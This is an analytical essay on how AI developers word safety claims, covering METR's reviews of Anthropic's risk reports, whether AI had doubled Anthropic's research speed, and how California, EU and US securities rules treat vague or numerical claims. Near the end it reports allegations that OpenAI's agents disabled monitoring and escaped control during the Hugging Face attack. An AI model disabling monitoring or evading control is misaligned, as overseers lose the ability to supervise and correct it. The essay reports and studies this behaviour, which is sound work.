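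METR took calibration more seriously. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects well. It was especially sceptical that staff could estimate how much a model they had not used for long might improve with better elicitation. The code speed-up test supports this doubt, because a change of scaffolding more than doubled the model's best score. Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their own productivity also ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between jobs, but some is probably error. Poor calibration could bias the survey in either direction, so it weakens the result but does not show that the true chance was higher.

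METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more participants, neutral wording, and a description of what access each person had to the model and for how long. If all 16 staff had chosen the under-1% option, Anthropic could have cited that as real support for "very low", although readers would still have to decide how far to trust the staff's judgement.

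### The rule for Opus 4.5 and Greenblatt's objection

Anthropic had used a similar survey in November 2025 to judge Claude Opus 4.5. That time, it set a rule that it would consider the model below the threshold if fewer than half of the participants believed it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was less than threefold.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
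|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 16, including people in general research and infrastructure roles |
| Rule set beforehand | Under half say yes, and median productivity below 3 times | None |
| Answers leaning towards yes | 2 called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 5 at first |
| Anthropic's summary | None of 18 believed it crossed the threshold | None of 16 believed it met the threshold |
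| Median productivity gain | 100% (2 times) | 100% (2 times) |

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a model could satisfy the Opus 4.5 rule and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of employees thought a model could do a junior researcher's job, that alone would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

Suppose that eight of the 18 participants had thought it 60% likely that the model could do the job, and the other ten had thought it 10% likely. Their average estimate would have been 32%. But fewer than half would have believed that the model could do it, so it would have fallen below the threshold under Anthropic's rule as long as the productivity estimates stayed low. A majority vote is a reasonable way to choose between two options when mistakes in either direction are about equally bad. To rule out a danger,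 however, a developer needs to show that the chance is small, and disagreement from a substantial minority of informed people is evidence against that.

None of the 18 said in the end that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, so the weakness of the rule did not affect that decision. It would have mattered more for Opus 4.6. The five people who first gave a different answer made up more than the quarter that would have worried Greenblatt, but well under the half that the old rule required. (Three of the five were forecasting what the model could do with improvements, so the comparison is loose.)

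By then, Anthropic had dropped the rule. It wrote that it had no "prespecified rule-out threshold" for the new survey, but would expect a model over the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its teams. The old rule was too lenient, but an outsider could have applied it to the published answers, whereas it is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as "many".

Anthropic gave a better reason for changing the participants. It said that heavy users tend to have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. It wanted to survey a wider range of staff in future and weigh both problems.

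### What METR concluded

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026. Anthropic gave it an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for faster AI progress. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and also veto publication, because the two were still testing the review process. METR could say publicly at any time that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR published a critical review in May. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

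METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April. For the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the report to state that one respondent never directly answered the question and that staff had considered only "modest" improvements in scaffolding. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original, in which the miscounted answer is a significant issue.

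METR also criticized Anthropic for simply asserting that AI research was a good early proxy for other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of models with human experts in each field.

METR also objected that AI could make research dangerously fast long before automating all of it. In its example, models do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people decide only the overall direction. Suppose, for illustration, that this work takes up 80% of a project's time and that models finish it almost instantly. The research would then be about five times as fast, unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power, held it back, but it would not be fully automated because people would still be doing essential work.

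Anthropic's recommendations for the industry apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic judged that its models did neither, but almost all its evidence was about automation. On acceleration, it had an early-stage analysis suggesting that progress had been "relatively steady" over the past year. It had "low confidence" in that analysis.

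METR rated its agreement with each major claim separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It answered "uncertain" to the claim connecting these two, that the lack of full automation is enough to consider the risk low.

### A conclusion that is probably right

METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this material meaningful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

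Others also judged the conclusion separately from the evidence for it. Greenblatt thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card. TheZvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing level of safeguards, but that the system for deciding this "has broken down". He added that every other developer's system was worse.

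A developer's document supports a conclusion if the developer would have had to write something different had the conclusion been false. By that standard, the survey gives little support to the claim of "very low" risk. Staff who privately put the chance of replacement at 30% would have ticked the same box, and Anthropic could have published the same summary. The qualitative answers give somewhat more support. Staff reported that the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself or weigh the organisation's priorities, and they would presumably have written something else about a model that could. But these comments describe the model as it was, and the question was about what it could do after three months of improvements.

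METR's grades partly hide this weakness. METR calls a flaw "critical" only if the flaw makes it disagree significantly with the key conclusion, so it can give a milder grade to a poor argument for a true conclusion. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic's answers had been inadequate.

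The outside evidence also has limits. Much of it arrived after the model's release, so it could not have reassured anyone at the time. If Anthropic had been wrong, the harm would have occurred during the months of use that revealed the mistake. The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, because a model is most likely to automate AI research inside an AI company, which may have reasons to keep quiet about it.

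In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect its tests for this threshold to be "load-bearing" in future, because it would write, for every clearly stronger model, the sabotage risk report that the threshold requires. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 and already had the required security in place, so both safeguards would have been in place even if the survey's answer was wrong. It then used the survey as the main support for a separate claim, that the risk was very low.

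For Opus 4.6, it made little practical difference whether the conclusion was well supported or only correct. It matters more for later models, because a report that reaches the right conclusion but omits the reasons it is right does not show that the developer's method will work on the next model. When METR published its review, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor METR's agreement covered.

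## Anthropic's claim that research speed-up was below a factor of two

In its May review, METR faulted Anthropic for overlooking a large speed-up in research short of full automation. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for such a speed-up at twice the earlier rate of progress. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In November it announced that it had met the threshold. METR saw the unpublished version of the August report, so readers can compare what a developer published with what it wrote privately at the same time, which is rarely possible.

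### What counts as a doubling

The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 describes two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed over an extended period without them. It must also be "plausible" that automation, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

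Anthropic defines the doubling exactly, as two years of baseline progress in one year. Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold increase overall. At double the rate, the increase in one year is 9², or 81-fold. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

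The other terms are open to more interpretation. Anthropic refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming a measure, and different measures can give different results. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

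The baseline must cover at least three model generations, but Anthropic does not give its dates or specify when AI contributions became "significant". Small differences in the baseline can decide whether the speed-up reaches a factor of two. Suppose progress is running at 1.9 times the average of recent years. If the fastest stretch without AI help was 10% quicker than that average, the ratio under the policy is 1.73. If AI was already adding 10% to the average, the rate without AI was lower and the ratio is 2.09.

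Anthropic attaches neither a probability nor a date to "expect." "Plausible" sets a low bar, which is cautious because it makes the threshold easier to reach. But in its one-line summary of the same condition, Anthropic writes that the reasons for the acceleration must "likely relate" to automation, which is a higher bar, since a 25% chance might be called plausible but not likely.

Anthropic had already reworded the threshold in April after readers pointed out that the language could be clarified, according to its log of policy changes. It again listed an "updated threshold" among the changes described in its August report. Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, found the new wording "harder to parse but fine".

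A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which places further requirements on Anthropic but does not oblige it to stop. If a risk report covers such a model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer, who publishes an assessment. If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, it would have to delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

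### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic published the 186-page report on 14 August. It covered the models in use on 15 July, including Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research and considered the most serious risks still low, but higher than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products. Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold of doubling research speed, but it was "less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted.

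METR read a private version of the report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that the speed-up was 1.97 by one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

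The public sentence was true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But in Anthropic's own example, a rate of 1.97 gives a 76-fold increase in a year (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold at a rate of 2. The year's progress would be about eleven days short of two years' progress at the baseline rate. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR's later 95% interval for its own main estimate was more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2.

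"Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2" gives readers an upper limit but almost no idea of how close the company was to it. Speed-ups of 1.3 times and 1.97 times both fit the description. Most people told that something costs less than $200 would be surprised to find it costs $197, unless someone had also told them the price was close to $200.

Unlike "mild uplift" or "on the cusp", "a factor of 2" has a sharp boundary, so the wording isn't vague. The fault is that Anthropic was unsure which side of the boundary it was on, and its public sentence conveyed much less of that uncertainty than its private text did. Suppose someone later establishes that the rate in July was above two. A reader who took the public sentence to express 95% confidence would have given that result a one-in-twenty chance, a surprise of 4.3 bits. A reader of the private version might have given it a one-in-three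 chance, a surprise of 1.6 bits.

Anthropic was not hiding a conclusion that the speed-up had passed a factor of two. If its best guess was just under two and was probably too high, then it thought the true figure was probably below two, and "not yet" was its honest judgement. It could have kept that judgement and added that its estimate was close to two and that the true figure might be higher.

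The public sentence also seems to measure a different quantity from the policy's threshold. As quoted, it is about how much AI has sped up research. The threshold requires overall progress to double, but AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase. If progress ran at 2.1 times the baseline and AI caused 80% of the extra 1.1, AI's own contribution would have raised the rate to only 1.88 times the baseline. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then be true of AI's contribution even though overall progress had doubled.

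### METR's own estimate

METR also measured the acceleration itself, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free to analyse data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

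The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR dated models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access.

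A rough calculation gives about a 40% chance that the index was rising at least twice as fast, if 1.9 is the middle of the range of likely values and the upper half follows a bell curve on a ratio scale. That is close to what "plausible" suggests, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

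METR based its overall judgement on much more than the index. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it is unclear how far this applies to more complex work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

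METR's comparison is close to the policy's, but its baseline is the average rate over 19 months, while the policy requires the fastest extended rate without much help from AI. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly "as it was a year ago", which makes the comparison sound like one between two moments rather than one against a 19-month average.

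METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are consistent, because an early warning threshold should be reached while the risk is still low. METR's "plausible" is also close to the wording of Anthropic's private text. The two organisations seem to have disagreed more about what the public should have been told than about the speed-up.

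### What Anthropic withheld, and why

Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's review of the February report. This time, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

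Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, is the company's responsible scaling officer. Under the policy, the holder of this post and the chief executive give final approval to each risk report. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that AI was accelerating the company's work, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

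This argument is a serious one for details of method, and it concerns safety as well as profit. If rivals learned which uses of AI speed up research most, the race that Anthropic says it worries about could become faster. Anthropic also gave METR access that METR called unprecedented. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing it would not necessarily have settled the question.

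The argument is weaker for the August wording. Readers could not learn how to achieve the speed-up from a central estimate of "just under two". Anthropic let METR publish the private wording in November, so by then it did not consider that wording too sensitive. It might have thought differently in August, before it had agreed with METR on what to publish, but nobody has given this as the reason.

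The redactions matter most for the second condition, that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling. Outsiders can examine the calculation METR made from the index, but not the main reasons METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on that share. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Three statements in nine days

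Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it described the threshold in its prospectus. Securities law can make a company liable if its prospectus misleads investors. An amended version from the start of November contained the phrase "may imminently meet". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November to say it had determined that "we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

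| Document, 2026 | Wording | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | "not yet by a factor of 2" | A rate clearly above 2 in mid-July |
| Private version, August | "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" | Proof that the evidence already excluded a rate above 2 |
| Prospectus, early November | "may imminently meet" | Hardly anything |
| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | Not met by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Evidence that this model does meet the threshold, if anyone can say what that involves |
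| Prospectus, 10 November | "have met", based on expected progress | Evidence that Anthropic did not expect a doubling |

Zinner thinks the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. They are logically consistent, since the policy allows a determination based on expected progress alone, and a company can expect a doubling that its current model has not produced.

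The statement about Mythos 5.2 is less clear. A single model can reach the threshold by being able to replace researchers, but the other route is a rate of progress, which is a property of a series of models and the organisation that builds them. Yet the policy also attaches duties to individual models that cross the threshold. If Anthropic has met it as a company but none of its models has, under this wording it could argue that no model is "highly capable" and that the compulsory outside review does not apply. Anthropic has not made this argument, and its broader plans for this level of capability include outside review.

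The move from "may imminently meet" to "have met" is harder to follow, because it happened within days and under the same policy. Anthropic may have changed its expectations or its reading of "expect". The second possibility also affects the August report. In July, Anthropic's central estimate was already just under two and research was getting faster, so it could well have expected its next models to bring the rate to two. As quoted, the public sentence addressed only whether the doubling had happened yet, although the policy in force also covered expected progress. Without a probability and a time horizon for "expect", outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met the threshold in July, in November or in between.

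Anthropic did resolve the doubt in the cautious direction, by declaring the threshold met. With an index at 1.9 and no agreement on causes, it could have argued that the speed-up was still below two. In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a leading developer's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some way to ignore it.

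### Who should have been surprised

Ajeya Cotra concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, bigger than the attack on Hugging Face.

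Part of Cotra's reason is that doubling the rate of progress takes a much larger increase in the work behind it. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year, or 9 together. Doubling that rate means a factor of 81 a year. If computing power keeps growing at the same pace, algorithms must contribute 27, which is 3³, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to roughly ten times the labour.

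Cotra calls this estimate, which depends on a simple model of research, very uncertain. It roughly agrees with informal polls in which Anthropic staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. If Cotra is approximately right, "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a company whose researchers were already working several times as fast. In that case, a reader who thought it meant everyone was doing slightly less than twice as much work would have been far off, even though Anthropic had warned in its policy against confusing the two measures.

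In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that he was not surprised, but was surprised that others were, including METR, whose team he says had not expected substantial acceleration. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, who expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had meanwhile published higher figures of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who changed their mind a great deal in November had made a mistake earlier.

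He has a point about the autumn, when the system cards gave readers a lower bound of 1.5. But the August sentence would not have corrected Greenblatt, because speed-ups of 1.15 and 1.97 times are both below two, and only the word "significantly" weighs against 1.15. If Anthropic had published its central estimate in August, forecasters would have had reason to revise their views almost three months before METR's assessment appeared.

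## Laws against misleading safety statements

A statement such as "not yet by a factor of 2" can be true and still mislead. Since January 2026, California has banned misleading statements about catastrophic risks posed by the most capable AI models, and US securities law restricts what companies may tell investors. These laws are much more effective against false figures than against vague adjectives. In its rules, the EU instead asks developers to give the regulator measurable risk levels.

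### What California requires

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or require them to be measurable, so a threshold as vague as "meaningful" help would probably satisfy it.

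SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind, so a developer can't use this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. The figures in SB 53 set which companies it covers, how much harm counts as catastrophic, and how fast developers must report incidents, but none of them measures what a model can do.

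Each new or substantially modified model must come with a transparency report that gives routine facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under their framework. A summary of results could give a success rate with its margin of error, or just the word "limited". If a developer redacts a figure, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. These duties don't apply if it writes an adjective instead of the figure, because it hasn't redacted anything.

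The law bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity is not enough if the developer's evidence was poor. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about risk covers smaller ones too.

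The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a July draft that would have required developers to explain their testing "in specific detail" and report how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The committee also proposed yearly outside audits from 2030. The final law contains none of these requirements. In September the committee listed late amendments that added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The exception may favour precise claims, because it protects developers who honestly report a number that turns out to be wrong.

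*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. The law does not expressly authorize any agency to set the level of detail, so the answer may depend on what the attorney general, and eventually a court, accepts as a "compliant document".

### What the EU's Code asks for

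The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes much closer to requiring testable claims. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. For the main dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, signatories must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also estimate when they expect a model to pass the next tier, for instance as a range of dates or a probability distribution. OpenAI's 2025 forecast that its models would reach High in biology "in the near future" would be too vague to be a good estimate.

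For each model, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and explain the safety margin, which has to allow for weak elicitation, among other things. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is nearly the same as stating which findings would refute the claim.

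The Code still lets developers choose the risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Risk estimates may be qualitative, so a developer can call a risk "low" without breaking the Code. The public may also see little of what developers report, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. For example, Google could give the AI Office a list of bottlenecks with success rates and tell everyone else that a model "does not yet consistently or completely" get users past them.

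The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose AI models from August 2026, including for supplying misleading information. The limit is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. No Commission fine under this power is publicly known.

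### Puffery and cautionary language

US securities law forbids a company to make an untrue statement of a material fact to investors, or to omit facts needed to keep its other statements from misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts assume that investors ignore general self-praise, which lawyers call puffery, so it is not material. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a bank that had called its risk management "highly disciplined". Courts would probably treat a developer's statement that it tests its models "rigorously" the same way.

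Vague adjectives can still create liability. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the Supreme Court held that directors could be liable for calling a share price "high" and "fair" if they did not believe it and the facts contradicted it. The Court held more generally in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut the basis a reasonable investor would assume it had. Under that rule, "we believe the uplift is limited" could mislead investors if the developer did not disclose that its only trial had found the opposite.

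Under a 1995 statute, listed companies are generally not liable to private plaintiffs for a forward-looking statement if they identify it as one and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the outcome differ. The statute protects numerical forecasts as well as vague ones, so it gives companies no reason to prefer vague wording. It doesn't cover statements of present fact, such as what a released model can do, or statements in initial public offerings, so it didn't protect the phrase "may imminently meet" in Anthropic's prospectus. However, courts apply a similar doctrine to cautious language in any offering.

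Hedged wording can be misleading under securities law. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. A developer that knows its model has crossed a capability threshold would therefore take a legal risk by writing that the model "may" cross it.

### One claim in two wordings

Suppose a developer about to release a model can describe it in two ways. The vague version is "The model may provide limited uplift to novices." The numerical version is "We are 90% confident that fewer than 15% of novices would complete this task, compared with 5% using internet search." An outside trial later finds that 30% of novices complete the task. The developer may have been honest and had reasonable evidence for its claim, or it may have already found 30% in its own trial and not disclosed the result.

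No court has decided such a case, so the outcomes below are predictions based on the wording of the rules. The securities-law predictions assume that the claim reached investors and mattered to them.

| Rule | Vague claim, honest developer | Vague claim, hidden trial | Number, honest developer | Number, hidden trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No violation | Arguable, because the state must show that "limited" misled people | No violation, because the good-faith exception applies | Violation |
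| EU Code | Too little for the regulator | Too little, and probably misleading | Meets part of what the Code asks | Misleading information |
| US securities law | Puffery or honest opinion | Arguable | Honest opinion | False opinion |

The honest developer risks little by giving the number under any of these rules. The wording matters most to a developer that hid its trial, because "90% confident" was a lie about what it believed, whereas "limited" gives its lawyers something to argue. In this example, vague wording therefore gives legal protection mainly to developers with something to hide.

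Even an honest developer that judges its own confidence well will sometimes make claims that turn out to be wrong, and each error could prompt an investigation into whether its confidence was reasonable. The developer might have to hand over internal emails even if it wins. Vague claims avoid this risk because no one can show that they were wrong.

Stating the confidence level also helps the developer legally. If the developer had written only that fewer than 15% of novices would succeed, a court might treat this as a statement of fact. If that statement appeared in a share prospectus and proved materially wrong, investors could hold the company liable without proving intent or carelessness. Adding "we are 90% confident" makes the sentence an opinion that allows for error, and it gives readers more information.

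### What regulators have pursued

Precise wording is riskier for a developer in a safety framework than in a claim. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty even if it acted in good faith. The attorney general can prove a breach with a test log if the framework says that safeguards apply once a model takes over three of ten test networks, but the developer can dispute the meaning of a vaguer threshold such as "meaningful assistance". OpenAI responded to the Midas Project's allegation in February by calling its own framework's wording ambiguous. No court is known to have ruled on that allegation or on SB 53's ban.

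Earlier cases against sellers of AI products fit the same pattern. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 for its medical software. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had called its detector of AI-written text 98% accurate, although tests on general text had found it 53% accurate. Both regulators could check these figures. But the FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which had marketed its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", a slogan with no figure to check. The FTC objected that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. A duty to have evidence before making a claim can therefore apply to vague wording too. All three companies had allegedly exaggerated what their products could do, whereas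 the worry about "limited uplift" is that a developer understates what its model can do.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the first prominent test of SB 53, and the law hardly applied. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase as vague as the wording in system cards. The July 2025 draft would also have covered a loss of control that damaged property rights, which might have included this attack.

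California sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws older than SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty sought as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Under the unfair-competition law, it need only show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to.

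The assurances that the complaint's introduction calls misleading are about OpenAI's own conduct. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under "strict control" and with "constant oversight", yet learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. "Strict" is a matter of degree, but records can show whether oversight was constant. A prosecutor has no comparable fact to check in a capability claim that uses wording such as "cannot rule out".

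OpenAI's spokesperson replied to the lawsuit by saying that California was singling out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit also cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence against it. Boone writes that Bonta cited the company's report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. In the complaint, the state treats OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew the danger. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says that Florida's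 suit accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT. That suit also draws on OpenAI's own statements. PPC Land reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's 2025 admission that one of its models had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Disclosing less, which a cautious lawyer might advise after these two suits, can create legal risk too. California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but only 27 to the public, so the company's silence about the others is part of the case against it.

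## What reviews of many safety documents found

All five cases involve disputed wording, so they may make vague claims look more common than they are. Stein-Perlman's critique covered three developers, and METR's reviews covered only Anthropic. Other researchers have examined larger sets of claims or documents, most using a fixed scoring method. They also found that developers rarely state what would prove their claims wrong, but the researchers' scores depend a good deal on what they chose to count.

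### How well the evidence supports the claims

For *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule collected 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the policies of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

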